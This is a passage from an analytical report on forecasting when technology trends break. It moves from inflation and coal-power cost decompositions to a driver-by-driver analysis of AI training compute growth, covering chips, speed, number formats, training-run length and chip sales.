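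Hendry and Hubrich proposed a third method, which forecasts the total directly but includes the past values of its parts among the predictors. In theory this can't do worse than using the total's past alone, because it uses the same information and more. They tested the three methods on euro area consumer prices, split into unprocessed food, processed food, industrial goods, energy and services. They fitted each model to data up to a given month, forecast one to twelve months ahead, and repeated this as they added later months.

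One month ahead, the most accurate model predicted the total directly, using components that an automatic procedure had selected. It was only slightly more accurate than a simple model of the total, which in turn did better than a model that included all five components. Twelve months ahead, the simple model was the most accurate. According to earlier work by Hubrich, adding up component forecasts did poorly at twelve months because unexpected shocks pushed several prices in the same direction, so the errors didn't cancel. Some components were also very hard to predict individually. The test period was too short for reliable significance tests, so the ranking could change with a few more years of data.

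Trend breaks tend to favour the simple model. Hendry and Hubrich distinguish four kinds of change that can upset a forecast that uses the parts:

| What changes | Equivalent in a computing forecast | Does it favour a model of the total alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The weight of each part in the total | One driver becomes a bottleneck, so only that driver still matters | Yes |
| The correlation between the parts | Designers can no longer make up for one driver with another | Yes |
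| The effect of a part on the later total | Larger caches stop making up for slow memory | Yes |
| The persistence of the total's own growth | Performance growth carries over less from year to year | Not clearly |

The computing equivalents are only analogies. Changing weights matter less for computing than for prices because, as long as the drivers multiply, each has a fixed weight of one in the logarithm of the aggregate. Fixed weights don't protect a forecast against the other changes, however.

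*Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate* (Hendry and Hubrich, 2011) calculates what happens when the underlying parameters shift just as someone makes a forecast. The shift makes all the methods less accurate but leaves their relative accuracy unchanged. Differences between the methods come from wrongly specified models and estimation error. US inflation data from before and after 1984 supported these predictions.

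This result is compatible with the idea that following the drivers helps to foresee a break, because all three methods learn only from past values. A model fitted to pipeline depths from 1990 to 2001 would extend their steady decline, even below the 6 to 8 FO4 delays that a clock pulse requires. Engineers knew about that limit from circuit physics, although the data had not yet reached it. The economists' result means that splitting an aggregate gives no warning of a break unless the forecaster adds such outside information about limits, and that the extra detail adds estimation error even when nothing breaks.

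### The floor under the cost of coal power

In electricity from coal, a split shows a limit that the aggregate curve hides. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed the average cost of a kilowatt-hour from US coal plants for 1882 to 2006, in 2006 prices. They built it up from its physical and financial parts:

cost = maintenance + (coal price + transport) / (energy density × efficiency) + construction cost × repayment rate / (capacity factor × 8,760 hours)

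Energy density is the heat in a pound of coal, and efficiency is the share of that heat the plant turns into electricity. The repayment rate is the fraction of the construction loan the owner pays each year, over an assumed 30 years. The capacity factor is the plant's actual output as a share of its maximum, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

The three main terms are added rather than multiplied, so logarithmic growth shares don't work here. The team instead measured each change in cost in cents and divided it among the variables. When two multiplied quantities change at once, part of the effect belongs to both, and the team split that part evenly. For example, if one quantity rises from 2 to 3 and another from 4 to 6, their product rises from 8 to 18, and each accounts for 5 of the increase of 10.

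| Driver | Effect on cost, 1902–1970 (cents per kWh) | Effect on cost, 1970–2006 (cents per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −15.04 | +0.02 |
| Capacity factor | −7.03 | −0.08 |
| Construction cost | −3.38 | +1.54 |
| Operation and maintenance | −2.94 | +0.17 |
| Coal transport | −0.71 | −0.29 |
| Coal price | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Energy density of coal | +1.01 | +0.25 |
| Interest rate | +0.20 | +0.24 |
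| Total | −27.24 | +1.76 |

Total cost fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970, and more than half of the fall came from efficiency. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. Average efficiency reached 32 to 34% by the 1960s and stayed there.

Plant efficiency was close to its limit. The heat cycle of a typical modern plant has a thermodynamic limit of about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment cut that by about 30%, to 32%. Individual plants reached 40% in the 1960s, and average efficiency kept rising in Europe and Japan, so the American plateau was an economic optimum rather than a physical limit. But even a rise from 33% to 43% would reduce fuel cost by only 23%, and nobody could repeat the earlier tenfold improvement.

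With efficiency flat, fuel cost depended mainly on the price of coal, which had fluctuated for more than a century without a clear trend. McNerney and colleagues explain that coal is a traded commodity, so if buyers could count on its price rising, they would stockpile it and push the price up at once. Construction cost behaved more like the cost of a technology, with long trends that reflect what engineers have learned. So if construction became steadily cheaper again, total cost would fall for a while and then approach a floor set by the cost of fuel.

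The study's figures can be used for a test that the team didn't run. From 1902 to 1970, total cost fell by about 3.3% a year, to roughly 3.1 cents. Extrapolating that trend from 1970 gives 0.9 cents for 2006, but the actual cost was about 4.9 cents. Fuel usually made up 50 to 65% of the total, or some 1.5 to 2 cents in 1970. The extrapolated total would have fallen below this fuel cost sometime between the early 1980s and the early 1990s. Someone who split the cost into its parts in 1970 could have seen that the trend would continue only with much cheaper coal or a new rise in efficiency.

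A forecast from parts would have been better, but still poor. Holding fuel and maintenance at their 1970 levels, and letting construction cost fall at its earlier rate, gives about 2.5 cents for 2006. That is half the actual cost, while the extrapolation gives less than a fifth. The fuel forecast would have been almost exactly right, since fuel cost was only 0.1 cents lower in 2006 than in 1970, despite rising 70% between 1970 and 1974. Nearly all of the error came from construction cost, which doubled between 1970 and 1987 after decades of decline.

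No calculation of headroom would have predicted that doubling. New laws required plants to control pollution, but sulphur scrubbers added only about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%. Longer construction times, smaller plants and falling productivity in construction also contributed, though economists had not settled how much each did. McNerney and colleagues compare the change to the end of the Model T. Ford lowered the car's cost steadily for two decades, then replaced it with better and more expensive models. A cost trend can break because customers or regulators start to demand a different product, even if every driver still has room to improve.

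The evidence that coal prices have no trend is also weaker than it looks. The team fitted a standard model in which the logarithm of each year's price equals the previous year's multiplied by a coefficient, plus a constant and a random shock. Shocks are permanent if the coefficient is 1, and the team estimated it at 0.956, with an error of 0.053. Statistical tests couldn't reject a value of 1, but they also couldn't rule out a price that slowly returns to an average. At 0.956, half of any deviation from that average would disappear in about 15 years.

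The floor also moves, because random shocks of about 8% a year add up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction after twenty years if they never fade. McNerney and colleagues gave no date or price at which total cost would meet the floor, and they didn't test their forecast on data left out of the analysis. The forecast is conditional, so nobody can score it in the same way as the chip industry's projections of clock speed.

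### What simple extrapolation offers

A forecaster who knows little about the drivers can still extend the aggregate trend and calculate the likely error. The usual model assumes that the logarithm of performance rises each year by a constant amount plus a random shock with standard deviation s. The forecaster estimates the constant from m past years and starts from the latest observation. For a forecast t years ahead,

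variance of the error = s² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from the future shocks. The second comes from the error in the estimated growth rate, which has variance s²/m and affects all t years alike. With s = 0.2 and 20 years of data, the error in a ten-year forecast has a standard deviation of 0.77, which means the forecast is typically off by a factor of 2.2. The formula assumes that the growth rate never changes, so it leaves out the error caused by a trend break.

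Extrapolation gives no advance warning of a break, but it can show when a run of bad years has become too long to be noise. Suppose performance has grown by about 50% a year, which is 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, and then the growth rate halves. The shortfall after t years is 0.2 × t. It reaches two standard deviations after about five years if s is 0.2, and after about one year if s is 0.1. Following the drivers is worth the extra work only if the forecaster spots the break before then.

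Forecasters who extrapolate must still choose which curve to extend. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies, notes that no method is generally accepted as superior, because the choice depends on the available data and experts, the field and the users' needs. Two common curves assume a constant percentage improvement, one for each year and the other for each doubling of total production. If production grows exponentially, both can fit the past equally well, and their forecasts will differ only when production growth changes.

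Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, show how much the choice matters. They studied storage, data transmission and calculation speed, each in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of the six series start in the nineteenth century, and each includes only the results that set a new record. The team fitted four kinds of curve:

- a single exponential
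- two exponentials joined at a break
- a curve whose doubling time shrinks to zero at a finite date
- a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially

The team could reject the single exponential for all six series. The other curves fitted about equally well but diverged wildly in the future.

Growth had sped up over the long run in all six series, so a count of past breaks will include accelerations as well as stalls. A forecaster worried about a stall should count the two separately. Nagy and colleagues doubted that their curve with one break would predict well, because a model that allows one change of trend gives no reason to rule out another. The fitted curve also can't be used to count every break in the series, since it allowed only one.

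### Combining the frequency of breaks with knowledge of limits

Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* proposes a way to use both kinds of forecast. In forecasting research, an *inside view* predicts from a detailed model of how something works, and an *outside view* predicts from how similar things have turned out. Muehlhauser suggests combining several outside views, weighted by relevance, and then adjusting the result with an inside view if the forecaster understands the causes well.

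Muehlhauser gives the speed of a single processor as one example. The trend had survived several changes in technology, so on an outside view it would probably survive another. But an inside view pointed to trouble with heat around 2005, because energy use per calculation was falling more slowly than calculations per second were rising. Muehlhauser thinks a well-informed inside view is the better guide in such a case, because the causes are well understood and few comparable trends exist.

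A reader of the post objected that this sounded like hindsight. A few experts' predictions of a break mean little if equally qualified experts predicted none, or if the same experts had predicted earlier breaks that never came. Another reader, a software developer, replied that people around him had expected the stall. He argued that light travels 15 centimetres per clock cycle at 2 gigahertz, so a chip one or two centimetres across can't run much faster than a few gigahertz. This argument gives roughly the right clock speed but the wrong cause, because heat stopped the increase before signal speed could. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster's model was correct.

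Outside views also have a weakness, which is that people can disagree about what to compare a trend with. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, prefers comparisons that have already proved useful in familiar cases. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that everyone who uses the method seems to pick a different comparison and get a different answer. Combining several comparisons makes the forecast depend less on any one of them, but the forecaster still has to choose how to weight them.

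The following calculation applies the proposal to clock frequency as it stood in 2001. The trend had then lasted 30 years without a lasting stall. A simple rule due to Laplace, which assumes no other knowledge of how often breaks occur, gives the chance of a first break within the next k years after n years without one:

chance of a break = k / (n + k + 1)

For the six years to 2007 this is 6/37, or 16%. The full record of clock frequency and three other computing trends suggests a similar figure. Clock frequency broke once in 33 years, the capacity of memory chips twice in about 32, the cost of hard-disk storage once in about 30, and transistor count not at all in 50. That makes four breaks in a combined 145 years, or 2.8% a year and about 16% over six years. Only part of this record existed in 2001. The true frequency may also be lower, because trends that broke attract more attention than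 those that didn't.

The forecaster then adjusts for headroom, based on how much more often a given warning appears before a break than at other times. If a calculated limit less than six years away had preceded 80% of past breaks, and had also appeared in 20% of periods without one, the warning would multiply the odds of a break by four. Odds of 6 to 31 would become 24 to 31, a probability of 44%.

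| Evidence about the limit | Assumed multiplier | Chance of a break within 3 years | Chance of a break within 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9% | 16% |
| The limit mostly reflects current practice | 2 | 16% | 28% |
| A calculated limit is near and nobody has a replacement | 4 | 28% | 44% |
| A physical floor is near and a shared budget is running out as well | 10 | 49% | 66% |

The multipliers are assumptions. A forecaster would have to estimate them from a record of past warnings, including the false ones. The forecasts about optical lithography belong in the second row, because experts mistook the limits of the lenses and habits of their day for physical limits. Clock frequency in 2001 fits between the last two rows, because pipelining was close to its limit and the industry had assumed more power in its own tables than packages could handle. A forecaster could have put the chance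 of a break by 2007 at about one half, three times the historical frequency.

The result is a probability for one driver. If there is also an even chance that another driver will fully replace it in time, the chance that the aggregate slows is half as large, or about one in four. The forecaster should also keep the two outcomes separate instead of averaging them. If clock frequency had doubled every three years from 2001, it would have reached 6.7 gigahertz in 2007, while a stall would have left it near 4. A company that planned for the average, about 5 gigahertz, would have been wrong in both cases.

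Neither Hendry and Hubrich's inflation tests nor the coal study compares how well the two methods predict when a technology trend will break. That comparison would need a list of trends chosen before anyone knew which would break, a dated probability from each method, and a penalty for false alarms. The chip industry's roadmaps come closest because they recorded figures for each driver in advance, but they included no probabilities.

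## What drives the growth of AI training compute, and which driver has a ceiling?

Forecasters can split the growth of AI computing in the same way as processor performance. A developer trains an AI model by running examples through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, after each batch. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and it is the product of four drivers:

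training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Speed per chip is the peak rate on the manufacturer's data sheet, and *utilisation* is the share of that peak the chips reach during the run.

For example, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, Meta used 16,384 chips in 2024 to train Llama 3.1 405B, a language model (a program that learns to predict text). Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips ran at 30 to 40% of that speed, together they would perform 4 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days.

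### The split since 2018

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, split the growth of training compute into its drivers for 63 frontier models published since 2018. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when released, and left out models adapted from existing ones. It fitted an exponential trend to each driver, then repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models. The ranges below cover the middle 80% of the results.

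| Quantity | Growth per year | Range | Share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | × 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Speed per chip | × 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| Training time | × 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Product of these three rates | × 3.65 | – | 100% |
| Training compute, fitted directly | × 4.17 | 3.74 to 4.62 | – |

The three rates multiply to 3.65, not the 4.17 estimated directly, because developers disclose different facts about different models, so each rate comes from a different sample. Over five years, this gap compounds to a factor of two. When Epoch used only models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct estimate.

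That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch often estimates a model's training compute from its hardware by multiplying the same drivers, so the two figures have to agree for those models.

Utilisation is the least certain driver. Epoch had estimates for only 22 models, which suggest that utilisation grew by a factor of 1.1 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 1.2. Epoch left it out because the sample was so small. If included, utilisation would account for about 7% of the growth in training compute.

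The shares change somewhat with the choice of models. If the analysis covers the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year, because chip speed rises in steps and an extra year can include an extra step.

The aggregate trend may already have broken once. In an analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, to a factor of about 4.2 a year. Including two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowers that to 3.3. Epoch tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. If so, part of the early growth came from using up spare hardware capacity,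 as processor makers had done with spare cooling capacity.

### Why longer training stops paying

A developer could physically train a model for five years, but a competitor who starts later can buy better chips and use better algorithms. If the first run is long enough, the later one will produce a better model.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline, and the computing that a dollar buys grows at a logarithmic rate g per year. The developer keeps the same chips throughout. For a run of L years,

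computing by the deadline = quality of chips at the start × L

If the developer starts slightly later, by d years, chip quality rises by a fraction g × d, while the time left falls by a fraction d / L. Waiting pays as long as g is larger than 1 / L. The longest useful run is therefore

L = 1 / g

Better algorithms add to g because they let the same amount of computing produce a better model. Rising budgets also add to g if the developer has to buy all the chips at the start. The table shows the 2022 results and one case the team added in May 2026.

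| What improves while the developer waits | Logarithmic growth per year | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| The same, but the developer adds new chips during the run | not a simple sum | 10.2 months |

Epoch AI later updated the second row. It assumed that algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result threefold each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. The formula gives 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35), or 0.715 years (8.6 months). Epoch's 90% interval, which accounts for uncertainty in both rates, is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

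Most of the uncertainty about the limit on training time comes from how fast algorithms improve. If they improved twofold a year, the limit would be about 12 months, and if they improved sixfold, it would be under six months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims expertise in the subject, puts gains in the core learning algorithm since 2018 at only about 30% a year. That rate would move the limit to 21 months, but it excludes gains from better training data, which can also make waiting worthwhile. The ceiling on training time would therefore rise if the other drivers slowed.

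Epoch left budgets out of the update because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. In the 2022 model, this reasoning is correct when only chips improve, but the case added in 2026 shows that it fails once algorithms improve too. A developer who fixes the training method at the start has to use that ageing method on every chip added later, so growing budgets again favour a later start. With Epoch's newer rates and the budget growth assumed in 2022, the 2026 formula gives a limit of about 6.6 months instead of 8.6. This is still inside Epoch's interval, but near its lower end.

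The benefit of a longer run also fades well before the limit. The figures below use the same formula, with a limit of 8.6 months, and compare runs that end on the same date. *Effective compute* is computing adjusted for the quality of the algorithms.

| Length of run | Effective compute, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 4.3 months | 82% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
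| 12 months | 94% |

Lengthening a training run from three months to 8.6 nearly triples its duration but raises effective compute by only half. The last 2.6 months add 6%, so a developer who values an early release or worries that a long run might fail would reasonably stop at around six months. The gains from pipelining also faded well before it reached its limit.

### When do training runs reach the limit?

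Epoch expects training runs to reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. It based this forecast on 38 language models released after 2020 that were among the five largest at publication. Their training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, compared with 1.53 in the broader sample.

The headroom formula allows a rough check. In a comment on a later blog post, an Epoch researcher said that recent large runs such as Llama 3's lasted 90 days. The table starts from three months in mid-2024.

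| Growth in training time per year | Limit of 6.1 months | Limit of 8.6 months | Limit of 14.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.3 | early 2027 | mid-2028 | 2030 |
| × 1.4 | mid-2026 | mid-2027 | early 2029 |
| × 1.53 | early 2026 | end of 2026 | early 2028 |

The middle cell matches Epoch's date. Modest differences in growth rate and limit spread the dates over four years, and every date depends on a single starting value. The same Epoch researcher put growth at about 30% a year across notable models, which corresponds to the first row.

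The blog post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, whose author worked with Epoch researchers in 2023, tested the 2022 model against records of past runs. It started with 746 training runs and discarded all but 95, mostly for lack of a recorded duration. The longest of the 95, from 2019, lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. That exceeded the shortest limit the model then gave, 5.4 months, but none of the others.

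The records didn't support the model's account of how developers decide. If developers delayed runs to get better chips, they would train on recent ones, but the average run used a 2.5-year-old chip that offered about half the best available computing per dollar. Runs with better chips weren't shorter either. New chips come out only every one to two years, so a delay of a few weeks usually brings no better hardware. Developers can also keep using their chips after a run ends, so buying many for a short run is less wasteful. Members of EleutherAI, a group of AI researchers, told the author they found hardware and software progress too unpredictable to plan around.

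These objections weaken the model more as a description of how developers behave than as an upper bound on the length of a training run. Developers have their own reasons to finish sooner. The Epoch researcher replied that they mainly weigh improvement during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly. The argument holds as long as some competitors start later and overtake the slow run, even if developers don't calculate an optimum.

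However, a model that gives an upper bound is little help in predicting when growth will slow, because run lengths could level off at four months for commercial reasons, years before they would have reached the bound.

There is some indirect evidence of how long developers now prefer training runs to be. On Epoch's trend, the largest runs should last about seven months by October 2026. But when NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, compares its 2026 Rubin chips with the previous generation, it assumes that a customer trains a model with ten trillion weights in one month. This is a manufacturer's example, not a measurement, but it suggests that NVIDIA considers a short run on many chips realistic. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, who says developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before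 they commit to a large run. This is the same reason for waiting that the model describes.

### Growth without longer runs

If training time stopped growing and the other drivers continued, training compute would grow about 2.4 times a year (1.69 × 1.41) instead of 3.65. It would double every 9.6 months instead of every 6.4. After three years, the largest run would use a little over a quarter of the compute the old trend would have given.

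The size of the break depends on which models are sampled. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute for the five largest language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. This figure is the better one to compare with the growth in training time, a factor of 1.4 a year, because both cover leading language models over nearly the same period.

| Models | Total growth per year | Growth in training time | Share of training time | Growth without it | Doubling time |
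|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest AI models since 2018 | × 3.65 | × 1.53 | 33% | × 2.4 | 6.4 months, then 9.6 |
| Five largest language models since 2020 | × 5 | × 1.4 | 21% | × 3.6 | 5.2 months, then 6.5 |

The slowdown in the second row is much milder, and a forecaster could easily mistake it for noise in the first year or two. Even the larger slowdown would matter less than it appears to, because an extra year of training adds much less effective compute than one would expect from the raw number of operations.

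Developers can also use more chips. To keep compute growing 3.65 times a year, they would have to multiply the number of chips in the largest run by 1.69 × 1.53, or about 2.6, each year, doubling it every nine months instead of every sixteen. Between Rahman's two endpoints, 800 chips in 2016 and 16,384 in 2024, the number grew only about 1.46 times a year. A leading developer can grow faster than the world's supply for a time by taking a larger share of it, since OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

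### Where faster chips came from

Chip speed itself has separate drivers. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has broken down the speed gains of the company's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most developers use for AI. His *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) shows peak speed rising a thousandfold in about ten years, from 3.94 trillion operations per second for a 2012 chip to 4,000 trillion for the H100. His *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extends the series to the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

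| Driver | Gain to the H100 | Gain to the B200 | Share of logarithmic growth to the B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats with fewer bits | × 16 | × 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | × 12.5 | × 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing | × 2.5 | × 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | × 2 | × 2 | 8% |
| Two dies in one GPU | – | × 2 | 8% |
| Product | × 1,000 | × 4,800 | 100% |

A *number format* is the way a chip stores a number, and formats with fewer bits are less exact but take less energy to process. Complex instructions save energy by doing more operations per instruction. Fetching and decoding an instruction and its data uses about 30 picojoules in an older manufacturing process, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. NVIDIA introduced instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which spread the 30 picojoules over 128 operations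 or more. *Sparsity* means the chip skips weights that engineers have set to zero, up to two in every four.

The products in the table match the speeds on the slides. But 12.5 is also exactly 1,000 divided by the product of the other three factors. Dally may have calculated it that way, in which case it includes the errors in those factors.

Estimates of the gain from number formats differ. The Next Platform attributes a factor of 4 in the same thousandfold gain to number formats and 100 to architecture. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes each number a quarter as long, but Dally counts a gain of 16 because the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. On the H100, each halving of the number of bits doubles the peak speed, as does the step from 8 to 4 bits on the B200. Dally's slides also count the step from 8 to 4 bits as a doubling, although he said in a talk published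 in 2026 that it gained almost fourfold.

The thousandfold figure also overstates the gain for training, because it is a figure for *inference*, which means running a model after it has been trained. It compares 32-bit arithmetic in 2012 with 8-bit arithmetic and sparsity on the H100. At 16 bits and without sparsity, the H100 reaches about 1,000 trillion operations per second, a 250-fold gain.

Part of the later growth came from using more power and silicon per GPU. According to Dally's 2024 slides, speed rose 5,000-fold but energy efficiency only 1,250-fold, so power per GPU must have risen about fourfold. The B200 consists of two dies, each as large as manufacturers can print, and NVIDIA counts them as one GPU. If Epoch's researchers counted dies instead, they would attribute some of the growth to the number of chips rather than to speed per chip, but training compute would stay the same.

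Manufacturing contributed little. In a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) measured its contribution by performance per watt and found a factor of three in twelve years, or less than 10% a year. The process names, which went from 28 nanometres to 4, would suggest a factor of seven, but the spacing of the chip's metal wires shrank by a factor of slightly less than three.

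NVIDIA's Rubin chips, the 2026 entry in the series, reach 50,000 trillion operations per second for inference, nearly 13,000 times the speed of the 2012 chip. They are 2.5 times as fast as the B200, but none of that gain came from shorter numbers, because both chips use 4-bit numbers.

Dally puts NVIDIA's 2017 V100 at 125 trillion operations per second for 16-bit training, and the figure for Rubin at the same precision is 4,000 trillion. Speed grew 32-fold in nine years, or 1.47 times a year, close to the 1.41 in Epoch's split. The trend in chip speed has not broken on this measure, although some of the growth came from larger GPUs.

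### How many halvings are left?

Number formats shrank from 32 bits to 4 in twelve years through three halvings, and only two more remain before they reach a single bit. If each halving doubles speed, the remaining gain is fourfold, enough to supply the growth in chip speed at Epoch's rate for about four years. If each quadruples speed, the most Dally's energy argument would allow, the gain is 16-fold, enough for about eight years.

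Each halving of the bits per number will probably help less than the one before. NVIDIA's 4-bit format takes 4.5 bits per number, because every group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor that shows how large they are. If that overhead stayed the same, a 2-bit format would take 2.5 bits and a 1-bit format 1.5, so going from 4-bit to 1-bit would cut memory traffic by a factor of three instead of four.

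Accuracy is also harder to preserve at each step. Dally said in 2023 that simply going from 8 bits to 4 would make accuracy "drop precipitously". His researchers avoided this with the shared scale factors and with *clipping*, which rounds rare large values down so that the few available numbers can represent the common small values more closely. Dally said clipping makes 4 bits almost as good as 6.

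Dally thinks there is still room for several doublings, though he says the easy gains are gone. He mentions formats with far fewer than 4 bits and says coding methods can even store a symbol in less than one bit on average. Storing numbers this way saves memory, but a chip may not be able to compute with them as efficiently. Dally's optimism is hard to check because his employer sells the chips and he declined to discuss unreleased designs.

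Gains from complex instructions have nearly run out, and a forecaster who watches only the number of bits would miss this. Complex instructions supplied 30% of the growth up to the B200, but Dally puts their remaining overhead at about 11% in current GPUs. Removing all of it would make the chips at most 1.11 times as efficient.

| Drivers that continue at their average rate from 2012 to 2024 | Growth in peak speed per year |
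|---|---|
| All of them | about × 2.0 |
| All except complex instructions | × 1.6 |
| All except complex instructions and number formats | × 1.2 |
| Manufacturing alone | × 1.1 |

So the growth of peak speed could slow a lot even if manufacturing runs into no new problems. These rates can't be applied directly to Epoch's split, which mostly uses 16-bit chip speeds. Developers who still train at 16 bits aren't using the full peak speed of chips they can already buy. Rubin's peak for training is 4.4 times as high at 8 bits as at 16, and 8.75 times as high at 4 bits. At the recent trend, an 8.75-fold increase equals more than six years of growth in chip speed.

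The remaining headroom depends on the number formats developers use now, and these are as uncertain as the starting point for pipelining was in 2001. Progress in number formats may stop, but developers have less reason to return to longer formats than processor designers had to return to shorter pipelines, because shorter numbers save energy.

### Engineering that keeps utilisation level

Keeping utilisation flat can take a lot of work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run to stay in the same place. As chips get faster and developers connect more of them, the chips more often have to wait for data, and engineers have to rewrite the software to bring utilisation back to its old level.

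Dally reports that NVIDIA had almost no time to tune the software before it submitted results for its new H100 to MLPerf, an independent set of speed tests. Six months later, the same hardware ran 2.5 to 3 times as fast. That gain equals about three years of growth in chip speed at Epoch's rate. But a split by drivers shows no growth from this tuning if it only restores the utilisation that developers had on the previous chips.

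If engineers could no longer keep utilisation up as clusters grew, training compute would grow more slowly, even if the number of chips, their speed and training time all stayed on trend. A forecaster who attributed none of the growth to utilisation would overlook this risk.

Utilisation can't make up for a stalled driver for long, because it can't exceed 100%. From 40%, it can rise at most 2.5-fold, which would take almost ten years at a growth rate of 1.1 times a year. The practical limit is lower, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data.

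The blog post also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a developer has 60% utilisation and buys more chips, utilisation drops to 40% because of slow connections, and better software then restores it to 60%. An engineer may reasonably call this a 1.5-fold software gain, but multiplying it by the growth in chips at constant utilisation counts it twice. The same happens when a new chip supports a shorter number format and researchers adapt the training method to it, since both the chip maker and the researchers can claim the gain.

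### What developers no longer publish

Compute growth can be split into its drivers only if developers report each one. Rahman notes that Google trained Gemini Ultra on even more chips than Meta used for Llama 3.1, but didn't report precise details. Many AI researchers contacted for the 2023 test didn't answer questions about the length of training runs, and many of those who did answer said they couldn't reveal the information.

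Missing data on run lengths can bias the estimated trend as well as make it less certain. If companies that publish run lengths train differently from those that don't, the trend describes only the companies that publish. The leading developers may reach the ceiling on training time first, and the sample would miss this if they don't publish their run lengths.

When a developer doesn't disclose the number format, Epoch normally assumes 16 bits on chips that support it efficiently. If the developer actually used 8 bits, the assumed speed would be too low by a factor of two on an H100 without sparsity. On Rubin, it would be too low by a factor of 4.4 for 8 bits and 8.75 for 4 bits. The uncertainty in chip speed therefore grows with each generation that speeds up shorter formats more than 16-bit ones.

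Outsiders can estimate the combined effect of some missing values from the others, but not each value separately. For example, a nine-month run at 30% utilisation uses as much compute as a 6.75-month run at 40% on the same chips. Someone who knows only the chips and the total compute can't tell which run took place, even though only the nine-month run exceeds Epoch's limit.

Epoch AI has begun to estimate from outside how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). These estimates can show whether a developer's total capacity is still growing, but not how long its largest training run lasted. A March 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* finds that final training runs account for a minority of spending on compute for research and development. A developer could therefore stop lengthening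 its final runs and put the added computing into experiments, and the growth in its total use would show no break.

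## Which shortage could slow the growth of AI computing next?

A developer that can't lengthen its training runs much further needs more chips, and growth in chip sales has already slowed. Epoch AI estimated in *Data Insights* on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI attributes the 2023 surge to the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which set off a rush for NVIDIA's new H100 chip.

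In January 2026, Epoch AI had reported faster growth, 3.3 times a year since 2022. The two estimates measure the same thing. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the January figure is a single trend fitted to quarterly sales, measured in H100 equivalents (a chip's speed divided by that of an H100). One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth gives 6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 37.5, and the cube root of 37.5 is 3.35. So 3.3 is the average of a fast year and two slower ones, and sales did not grow at that rate in either period.

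The quarterly figures behind the January estimate show the same change of pace. Their total rose from about 91,000 H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, a factor of 5.9. The coverage also widens, because the rows for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only in 2024. In the first quarter of that year, these three add 232,000 H100 equivalents to the 693,000 from NVIDIA and Google. If Epoch fitted its trend to the table without adjusting for this, the one-third increase would raise average growth over three years by about 10% a year.

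*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of the January estimate, gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 times a year. The October figure of 2.5 is below this range. The interval is based on one constant growth rate, so it doesn't allow for a trend break. Extending the January trend for three years gives 2.3 times as much new computing power as using the October figure.

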